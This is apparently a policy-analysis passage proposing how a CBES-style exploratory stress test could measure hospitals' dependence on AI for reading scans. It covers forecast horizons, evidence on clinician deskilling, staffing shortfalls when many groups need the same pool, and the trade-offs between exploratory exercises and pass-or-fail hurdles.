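The CBES took 350 days from launch to results. Participants had 127 days to answer the first round and 50 for the second, about half of the total.

The Bank of England noted in its results that carbon prices had apparently risen slightly more in the meantime than in the first year of the Early Action scenario. Fossil-fuel prices were much higher, largely because Russia had invaded Ukraine. These changes didn't spoil the exercise, because neither makes much difference to losses added up over 30 years.

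AI forecasts moved much further in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that in three months Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed the dates only slightly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

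They changed their minds mainly because of METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

An AI exercise launched on January 1, 2026, and run on the CBES timetable would have published its results on December 17, using scenarios that predated all of these revisions. Its organisers also could not have corrected for the error by assuming that AI always moves faster than expected, because one scenario, *AI 2027*, turned out too fast on some measures and too slow on another. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario,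 a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, however, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

These views come from one group of forecasters and concern AI research, not hospitals, which adopt technology slowly. But they make a 30-year scenario very hard to defend, because nobody can say what a radiologist's job would be in 2056.

A one-year horizon would avoid that problem but miss the build-up of dependence. It would be better to base the horizon on how long it takes to rebuild the skill. Specialist training in radiology takes about five years in the UK, so a six-year horizon would include the effect of cutting training places now. It would also leave time for new trainees to qualify if the results were alarming. Insurers can train claims assessors faster, so a test of claims assessors could use a shorter horizon.

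Even a six-year horizon may be long. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, hospitals might reach the level of dependence in the No Limits scenario well before year six. They would still need a fallback, because even an excellent AI system can be hit by a cyberattack or lose its licence.

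The test therefore needs a rule for updating its scenarios, and the simplest is to tie participants' answers to levels of dependence instead of dates. In No Limits, each group loses 20 radiologists over six years, or about 3.3 a year. If each group instead loses five in the first year, dependence is growing at 1.5 times the expected pace. At that pace, each group will be down to 60 radiologists after four years. The organisers would change only "year six" to "year four", because a group's account of how it would cope with 60 radiologists is still valid. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same kind of multiplier to grade their scenario.

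Organisers could make this comparison every six months. They would need new answers only if AI changed in a way that altered the meaning of the old ones, for example if it began to read most scans without a radiologist. Announcing this rule in advance would remove the temptation to postpone the exercise until forecasts had settled.

### Later dependence, today's hospital

If the test holds a hospital fixed as it is today, it also holds the hospital's dependence on AI at today's level. The test can instead assume a level of dependence that would be expected only later, as the CBES did with weather.

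Each group would assume that tomorrow it has the dependence expected in year six. Twenty of its 80 radiologists have left, and the other 60 have grown used to reading with AI. Everything else is as it is today, including the 4,000 scans a day, the budget and the supply of temporary staff. When the AI stops, the 60 radiologists can read 2,400 scans a day, so unaided capacity is 60%. That leaves 1,600 scans a day unread, compared with 800 if the group still had today's staff.

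As with the fixed balance sheet, a group cannot make its result look better by promising to solve the problem by year six. Its managers can also answer from real rosters and contracts. The organisers should ask them to remove from the roster the 20 radiologists most likely to leave, who will often be the oldest. The oldest radiologists also learned to read scans before AI arrived, so the group would lose a larger share of its skill than of its staff.

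Like the CBES, this method does not show when the group would have noticed the problem as it developed. Groups could therefore repeat the calculation with 75, 70 and 65 radiologists, and say at which number their plan stops working.

### How much skill the remaining doctors might lose

The snapshot needs an estimate of how well the remaining 60 radiologists would read without AI. The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

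*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the system switched on or off depending on the date. Doctors therefore still did some colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, and the study compared those from the first three months with colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived. The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

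Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4%. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study cannot show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the change. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in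 only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, which loss of skill alone would not obviously explain. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

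| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among the less experienced doctors while they were using AI. Some of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss, and the experience they gained throughout could have hidden one. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though those doctors may also have been learning.

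The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. A hospital test could reflect both findings by having doctors read scans less well in the first weeks of an outage and then recover. However, the Polish doctors had used AI for only about three months, and neither study covered radiologists who train with AI from the start. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

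Organisers should therefore use a range from no loss to a loss of about a fifth, and label it as borrowed from another branch of medicine. They also have to convert the loss into a change in unaided capacity, because a radiologist who misses more cancers may still read as many scans. One way is to assume that the group restores quality by having a second radiologist check one scan in five. The same 2,400 readings a day then cover only 2,000 scans, and unaided capacity falls from 60% to 50%. The one-in-five rate is an assumption that neither study measured.

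Hospitals could soon replace the borrowed figure with their own. On randomly chosen days, radiologists would record their findings before seeing the AI's, and the hospital would compare the two. This would also give the radiologists regular practice at reading scans without AI. Patients would lose little, because the AI could still check every scan before the report went out. The same test is much harder in colonoscopy, because the AI can't check the recording for a growth that the camera missed.

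### When ten plans need the same people

With 60 radiologists and no second checks, each group is 40 radiologists short. Suppose all ten groups write in their first-round plans that they will hire 40 temporary radiologists from a national pool of 100. Any one group could do this, but together they would need 400.

| | Temporary radiologists hired | Share of scans read |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails at one group | 40 | 100% at that group |
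| AI fails at all ten, and they share the pool equally | 10 each | 70% at every group |
| AI fails at all ten, and the highest bidders win | 40 at two groups, 20 at one, none at seven | 100% at two, 80% at one, 60% at seven |

In each of the last two cases, the country's 700 working radiologists read 28,000 of its 40,000 daily scans, so higher pay changes which patients wait but not how many.

In the second round, the organisers would tell every group that the plans together need 400 temporary radiologists and that only 100 exist. In the CBES, few banks said what they would do at this point. The organisers of a hospital test can ask for a fuller answer, because it is easier to count radiologists than to judge whether other lenders would step in. Each group would have to submit a new plan that used no more than ten temporary radiologists, unless it could show why it would get more.

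Many groups would probably turn next to companies that read scans remotely. After sharing the pool equally, the ten groups still have 12,000 unread scans a day. If the remote companies can take only 3,000, the second set of plans fails as the first did, and it fails completely if those companies depend on the same AI. The organisers would have to add up the demand for remote reading too, and ask the groups again.

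Other groups would delay routine scans. Each group can read 2,800 scans a day, enough for all 1,200 urgent ones, so this plan works at first. But over a three-month outage of 60 working days, each group would build up a backlog of 72,000 scans, some of which would show unsuspected cancers. A group might also assume that the government would lift a ban early. That is a legitimate answer, provided the government learns that ten hospital groups are relying on an early end to the ban.

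Most plans that would increase the total number of readers have to start years earlier. To close the remaining gap, each group would need to keep 30 more radiologists than it otherwise would, which would cost £4.5 million a year. The groups could spend less by buying AI from different suppliers. If no more than two groups lost their AI at the same time, they would need at most 80 temporary radiologists, and the pool of 100 would be enough. That would protect them from the failure of one supplier in No Limits but not from the ban in Late Limits, which applies to every supplier, so it is useful to test a plan against more than one scenario.

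The CBES also tested plans against doubled losses. The hospital version could similarly add the second checks on one scan in five. Each group would then need 120 radiologists, 60 more than it has, so the ten plans together would need 600 temporary staff.

### If AI writes the answers

A busy hospital manager might have an AI model fill in the questionnaire. The answers would probably be fluent and complete, but the manager would learn very little from them. If all ten groups used the same model, they might also submit nearly the same plan and overlook the same problems.

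The CBES had an earlier version of this problem, since boards can leave their thinking to consultants just as they can to an AI model. Participants relied heavily on outside companies to compile their submissions, and the Bank of England told them to do more to scrutinise the data and projections they had bought.

A ban on AI would be hard to enforce and would prevent sensible uses, such as checking a roster for errors. Asking for evidence that a model cannot make up convincingly would be better: signed contracts with staffing agencies, the names of radiologists who have agreed to return from retirement, and results from the days when radiologists read images before seeing the AI's findings. The organisers could also question managers in person about their plans. As the Bank did, they would request board papers and a summary of what senior managers had challenged.

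The most reliable check is a short drill in which the department works without AI for a morning, then runs the AI for safety. The drill tests whether people can carry out the plan, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The second round also helps, since ten AI-written plans that each require 40 people still require 400 in total.

### Who would run it

The Bank of England could run the CBES without a new law. It already supervised the participants, and it presented the exercise as part of its existing legal duties to keep firms sound, protect insurance policyholders and maintain financial stability. Few other sectors have one authority with such broad duties and so many people who can build scenarios.

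In English health care, for example, the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates medical devices (including AI that reads scans), and the government sets the training budget. An inspector could find that a hospital had too few radiologists but could not train more. The device regulator could withdraw a faulty AI product but might not know how many hospitals could manage without it.

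The organiser would need the power to demand answers, because the groups least able to work without AI have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary exercise. It would also need to see all the plans at once and keep them confidential, since competing hospitals may be unwilling, or legally unable, to share their hiring plans with each other. Finally, it would need a duty to repeat the test. The Bank had no duty to repeat its climate exercise and has not run a second one.

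The health ministry has the most power to act on the results, but it would be a poor choice to run the test alone because it benefits from the savings when hospitals employ fewer radiologists and would be blamed for a shortage. A regulator with a duty to protect patients could run the test instead, and the law could require the ministry to respond publicly within a few months. The regulator could borrow modelling staff from a central bank or a university, but it would need its own radiologists to judge whether the hospitals' answers were realistic.

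A voluntary pilot could start without any of these powers. Ten groups could agree to report how many radiologists they have, how many scans those radiologists can read without AI, and where they would look for help. Adding up the answers would take an afternoon and would show that, even with today's 80 radiologists each, the groups would need 200 temporary staff in total if their AI failed at the same time, twice as many as the pool contains.

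## Whether exploratory tests suit slow AI risk better than regular pass-or-fail tests

Choosing between an exploratory exercise and a pass-or-fail test means deciding separately how far ahead the test looks, how many scenarios it uses, how often it runs, whether it has a hurdle, and what follows a bad result. The CBES had a long horizon and no hurdle, while the Bank of England's capital test has a short horizon and a hurdle, but designers can mix these features.

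Under the European Banking Authority's draft method, *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), European banks will take a three-year test that has no pass mark, like an exploratory test, but supervisors will use the results when they review each bank. An American regulator once ran a quarterly test with a pass mark on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which owned or guaranteed trillions of dollars of mortgages. Each test covered ten years. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines why the test gave no warning before both companies collapsed in 2008.

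Two exercises outside banking look far ahead and apply a pass-or-fail threshold, but leave others to fix any shortfall. NERC oversees the reliability of North America's main power grids, and its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) compares projected electricity supplies with the margins that planners require. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) tests the finances of American public pensions and disability benefits over the next 10 and 75 years.

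| Test | Horizon | Main scenarios | Frequency | Hurdle | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBES | 30 years | Three | Once | No | Private feedback |
| Bank of England capital test | 5 years | One | Every other year | Yes | The bank may have to strengthen its capital |
| European bank test | 3 years | Two | 2025, then 2027 | No | Supervisors take it into account |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 10 years | Two | Every quarter | Yes | A higher capital requirement |
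| North American grids | 10 years | One | Every year | Yes | Recommendations |
| Social Security | 10 and 75 years | One | Every year | Yes | Recommendations to lawmakers |

Testing hospitals' plans against several scenarios is useful, but a regular pass-or-fail test could do that too. The time horizon and the pass mark matter more to the comparison, and a worked example can separate their effects.

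### Passing until it is too late

In the invented hospital case, suppose each group can initially read 80% of its scans without AI. This unaided capacity shrinks by a tenth each year, about twice as fast as in the No Limits scenario, as radiologists leave and those who stay get less practice. To pass, a group must meet a regulator's hurdle of 50%. Retraining takes four years and adds no capacity until it is complete.

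| Year | Unaided capacity | Annual test of the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | Pass |
| 1 | 72% | Pass |
| 2 | 65% | Pass |
| 3 | 58% | Pass |
| 4 | 52% | Pass |
| 5 | 47% | Fail, and retraining starts |
| 6 | 43% | Fail |
| 7 | 38% | Fail |
| 8 | 34% | Fail |
| 9 | 31% | Retraining finishes |

By year 9, just before the newly trained radiologists started work, the group could read 1,240 of its 4,000 daily scans without AI, barely more than the 1,200 that are urgent. Nobody cheated, and the group failed the first annual test after its capacity dropped below the hurdle.

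Testing more often would hardly help. A quarterly test would catch the failure half a year sooner, but capacity would still fall to 33%, instead of 31%, before the retraining finished.

If the regulator had asked for a ten-year projection at the start, it would have seen capacity falling to 50% after about four and a half years. Retraining takes four years, so it would have had to begin within about six months. The projection uses the same 50% hurdle as the annual test but gives the warning five years earlier because it looks ahead. Removing the hurdle from the annual test would not have given an earlier warning. The group would still have reported 52% one year and 47% the next, but would not have had to classify the second result as a failure.

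The test's horizon has to cover the time needed for retraining plus the wait until the next test, which here makes five years. It need not be ten years, or even longer than the horizon of a bank's capital test. An annual test that applied the hurdle to capacity projected five years ahead would fail the group at the start, when that projection is 47%. With a four-year horizon, the group would pass at first, with projected capacity of 52%, and fail a year later, too late to finish retraining before capacity dropped below 50%.

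A regulator could also keep testing only the present level and raise the pass mark. Capacity of 76% falls to 50% in four years at this rate, so a group that started retraining at 76% would have just enough time. But choosing 76% requires a forecast of the rate of decline. If capacity shrank by only 5% a year, the group could wait until 61% to start retraining.

### How fragile the early warning is

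Small changes in the assumed rate of decline move the deadline a long way.

| Annual decline | Capacity reaches 50% after | Latest start for retraining | First failed annual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.2 years | In about five years | Year 10 |
| 8% | 5.6 years | In about 20 months | Year 6 |
| 10% | 4.5 years | In five and a half months | Year 5 |
| 12% | 3.7 years | Four months ago | Year 4 |
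| 15% | 2.9 years | 13 months ago | Year 3 |

After one year, a group that loses 8% of its capacity a year would be at 74%, and one that loses 12% would be at 70%. A few resignations could account for that difference, yet the first group had 20 months to start retraining, while the second was already late when the exercise began. Organisers should therefore publish a range of deadlines and repeat the projection every year.

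Electricity planners face much the same problem. PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, expected to have 29.7% more supply than peak demand in summer 2026, and it needed only 18.6%. It would have passed a test of that year alone by 11 percentage points. But NERC projects that PJM's margin will shrink while the required margin grows. PJM would still pass in 2028, with 24.3% against a required 21.9%, but would fall short in 2029, with 18.9% against a required 23.9%.

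The assessment came out in January 2026, so it gave about three years' notice of a shortfall that may not happen. The forecast for ten-year growth in summer peak demand across the continent had risen by 69% in a single year, mainly because of data centres. Newer forecasts for PJM and Texas indicate that some large projects have slowed or fallen through. The assessment also left out most of the power plants that regulators had recently fast-tracked.

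The warning can still be useful if the shortfall never arrives, because planners may prevent it by building more or keeping old plants open. If we judged a long-range test only by whether its forecasts came true, we would count that success as an error. Similarly, hospital groups that began retraining in time would never reach the projected 31%.

### What a hurdle adds

Nobody has to act on a projection. When the hospital group learns that it has six months to start retraining, it can still read 80% of its scans unaided and the AI is saving it money. A manager who dislikes the projection can argue that it should assume a slower decline, and wait another year. This is much harder if the group and its regulator have agreed in advance on a hurdle and a rate of decline. The American banks that failed the 2009 test raised money within months, while vague answers in the CBES had few consequences.

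However, a pass-or-fail test has to come with an obligation to act on a failure. Social Security's retirement fund fails both its ten-year and its 75-year test, and the trustees' best estimate is that the retirement and disability funds together will run out of reserves in 2034. The trustees can only recommend that lawmakers act. According to the Social Security Administration, the last report to show a positive balance over 75 years was in 1983, after a major reform that year. Lawmakers have not closed the gap in the more than four decades since, even though the test has a long horizon, a clear measure and published results.

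Lawmakers have been able to wait because the programme has kept paying full benefits. The trustees warn that if the government delays until 2034, the changes will be much larger and spread over fewer years and generations. Congress could raise a tax fairly quickly in an emergency, but a hospital that waited until its last year of adequate capacity would still need four years to train its staff.

A pass mark also makes institutions easier to compare, mostly because setting one requires people to agree on a measure first. If ten hospital groups all report the share of scans they could read without AI, the regulator can ask why one is at 70% and another at 45%. An exploratory exercise could also use a common measure, but its organisers can more easily put off agreeing on one. In the CBES, lenders used their own models, and their estimates for the same companies differed tenfold.

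Repeating the test on the same basis creates a record. The Social Security reports list the 75-year balance for every year since 1982 and explain why it changed. In 2026 the shortfall grew from 3.82% to 4.42% of taxable payroll, mainly because the trustees lowered their long-run assumption from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman. Readers can see that much of the change came from a new forecast rather than from anything that happened to the fund that year. A similar record for hospitals could show whether a change in results came from a real loss of skill or from a new estimate of how fast skill declines.

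### What a hurdle can get wrong

There is no agreed standard for how much unaided capacity a hospital needs. The Bank of England says the severity of its capital scenario and the level of its hurdle together reflect how bad a shock policymakers want banks to withstand. Unaided capacity of 50% may be ample for a two-day outage, but over 60 working days it would leave a backlog of 120,000 scans. Setting a hurdle for hospitals therefore also requires deciding how long an outage patients should be protected against.

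A single percentage can also hide a serious gap in one type of scan, such as breast screening. Separate pass marks for each type would fix this, though each would need its own justification.

Even a sensible threshold can prove wrong in practice. In March 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee decided that the financial system should be able to complete payments on the day they are due. The Bank's 2022 cyber test examined what would happen if firms missed that deadline after an attacker, helped by an insider, redirected payments at two of them. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) reports that the test reinforced the committee's view that trying to recover by the deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it. The test also indicated that a firm might be unable to restore its service until a supplier recovered.

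The committee revised its standard in March 2023 to allow for both situations. A pass-or-fail test might have given firms a reason to rush out payments before checking that the data was clean. A hospital that had to read a fixed number of scans by midnight during an AI outage could have a similar reason to hurry its radiologists, who might then miss cancers.

Passing a test can also create false confidence. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reported more than enough capital in all 24 quarters that their test was in force. Fannie Mae's corrected accounts later showed that it had fallen short of a separate minimum in 2002 and 2003. Prominent economists, including Joseph Stiglitz, concluded in 2002 that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the test's standard. In September 2008 the government declared both insolvent and took control of them. They eventually received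 $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

Frame and colleagues found that the regulator had built its model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and had never updated it, although lending practices had changed. During the crisis, borrowers defaulted four to five times as often as the model predicted. The test's scenario was also too mild. In it, house prices fell by 11%, after rising for the first two and a half years, while actual prices fell by 18%. Updating the model and adding data such as borrowers' credit scores would have revealed a shortage of capital a year earlier. If the scenario had used the actual fall in house prices, the shortage would have been apparent by the end of 2006.

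The ten-year horizon did not help because the test covered only mortgages the companies already held, and mortgages made in 2007 and 2008 caused most of the damage. A hospital that projected ten years ahead with today's staff and skills would likewise pass every year at 80%. A long horizon gives early warning of AI dependence only if the projection allows for that dependence to grow.

The regulator's legal duties may have contributed to the failure. It had to publish the whole model, including its parameters, so any important change would have been cumbersome. An AI test with the same legal weight could go out of date much faster than a mortgage model. Organisers of an exploratory exercise can change the method each time, although this makes the results harder to compare over time, which is part of what makes repeated tests useful. Exploratory exercises can also create false confidence. Some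 in the industry treated the mild losses in the ECB's 2022 climate exercise as a reason not to raise capital.

Finally, institutions may try to improve their test results instead of reducing the risk, as some European banks did by changing their models between stress tests. In *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests*, Niepmann and Stebunovs contrast this with the United States, where the Federal Reserve makes its own projections using the same model parameters for every bank.

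If hospital groups calculate their own capacity to work without AI, some will count radiologists who have not read a scan alone for years. A regulator could instead measure performance directly by switching off the AI's findings on a day it chooses. The easiest way to get a good result would then be to keep staff in practice, because effort spent on passing does less harm when the test closely resembles the emergency.

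### Moving from exploration to a threshold

These difficulties are reasons to explore AI dependence before setting a binding hurdle. The Bank of England already names AI adoption as a possible subject for an exploratory exercise. Under its November 2024 framework, the Bank might first explore a risk in a desk-based exercise and later include it in the scenario for a capital test. It might also use an exploratory exercise to examine a weakness that a capital test revealed.

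In these examples the Bank carries over a risk or a scenario, but the hurdle is still a capital ratio. For AI dependence, somebody would also have to turn the exploratory findings into a new hurdle.

Climate risk is now moving into regular tests. In June, the EBA (2026) published a draft method that would include climate in the EU-wide bank test for the first time. The 63 participating banks will add climate shocks to the recession already in the main test. They will calculate the effects in a separate module, which will not change their main results at this stage.

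The regular test covers climate risk over a much shorter horizon than the exploratory exercise did. The CBES covered 30 years, but the module covers a sudden change in climate policy over three years and floods in the first year only. The ECB reasonably argues for shorter scenarios because floods and abrupt policy changes can hurt banks at short notice. For hospitals, however, shortening the horizon in this way would remove the early warning. Unaided capacity three years ahead is 58%, so the group that needs to start retraining within six months would pass comfortably.

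A better sequence for AI dependence would include the projection in every exercise and make the hurdle binding in stages. In the first exercise, the regulator would publish a provisional hurdle with no penalty for missing it, much as the Bank did when it tested firms against its payments deadline. Each group would report its present and projected capacity and run a short drill without AI. The regulator could then check whether the groups above the hurdle coped better in the drill, and would change the measure if they did not. In the next exercise, any group that expected to fall below the revised hurdle before it could retrain would have to start retraining.

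Such a sequence takes time, and unaided capacity keeps falling in the meantime. With a decline of a tenth a year, the delay has these effects:

| When retraining starts | When it finishes | Capacity just before it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| In five and a half months | Year 4.5 | 50% |
| After a one-year exploratory exercise | Year 5 | 47% |
| After two and a half years, roughly what the CBES took from proposal to results | Year 6.5 | 40% |
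| At the third of three exercises held every two years, starting now | Year 8 | 34% |

One year of exploration loses three percentage points, which may be acceptable if the resulting pass mark measures the right thing. A slower timetable, with feedback after the first exercise and consequences only after the third, might suit bank capital, but it would leave the hospital groups little better off than an annual test they first failed in year 5.

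### When waiting to learn costs too much

The harm from waiting depends mainly on how quickly an institution can rebuild what it has lost. Suppose an insurer's unaided capacity also shrinks from 80% by a tenth each year, but it can train new claims assessors in six months. The insurer would fail an annual test of its present capacity in year 5, and that capacity would fall to about 45% before the new assessors started work. An ordinary pass-or-fail test works well enough in this case, and a regulator could spend several years exploring before setting the hurdle.

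Skills are much harder to rebuild when only the people who have them can teach them. Suppose each radiologist who can read scans without AI can train one newcomer at a time, training takes four years, and nobody else leaves. A group with 40 such radiologists can get back to 80 in one round of training. A group with 31 needs two rounds, or eight years, and a group with ten needs three rounds, or twelve years. A group with none would have to bring in teachers from elsewhere, and if all ten groups had declined together, there might be no teachers left in the country.

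These numbers are invented, but they suggest a less arbitrary way to choose a hurdle. Below 40%, a group can no longer recover in one round of training, and below 30% it cannot read its urgent scans. A regulator could defend a hurdle of 50% as the 40% needed for recovery plus a margin for error, without waiting for experts to agree on the ideal level.

Waiting to learn is therefore too dangerous when an institution declining at a plausible rate would fall below the level it can recover from before it could finish retraining, especially if the loss would be permanent. A hurdle set too high wastes money, but the regulator can lower it the following year, whereas it cannot replace the last teachers if they retire while it waits.

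The regulator could explore without using up this time by setting a temporary floor, which would forbid the groups to let their unaided capacity fall further during a one-year exercise. If the whole decline came from radiologists leaving, each group would have to keep eight people it would otherwise have lost, at a cost of at most £1.2 million. At the end of the year, each group would still have five and a half months to start retraining. If the exercise showed that the danger was small, the group could resume reducing its staff.

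The floor needs only a rough measure, because it compares each group with its own recent past rather than with a national standard. It would have to protect practice as well as headcount, since 80 radiologists who never read a scan alone could lose much of their skill even if none of them resigned. The regulator should also set an end date, so that groups have a reason to help finish the exercise and hospitals do not pay indefinitely for a precaution nobody has shown they need.
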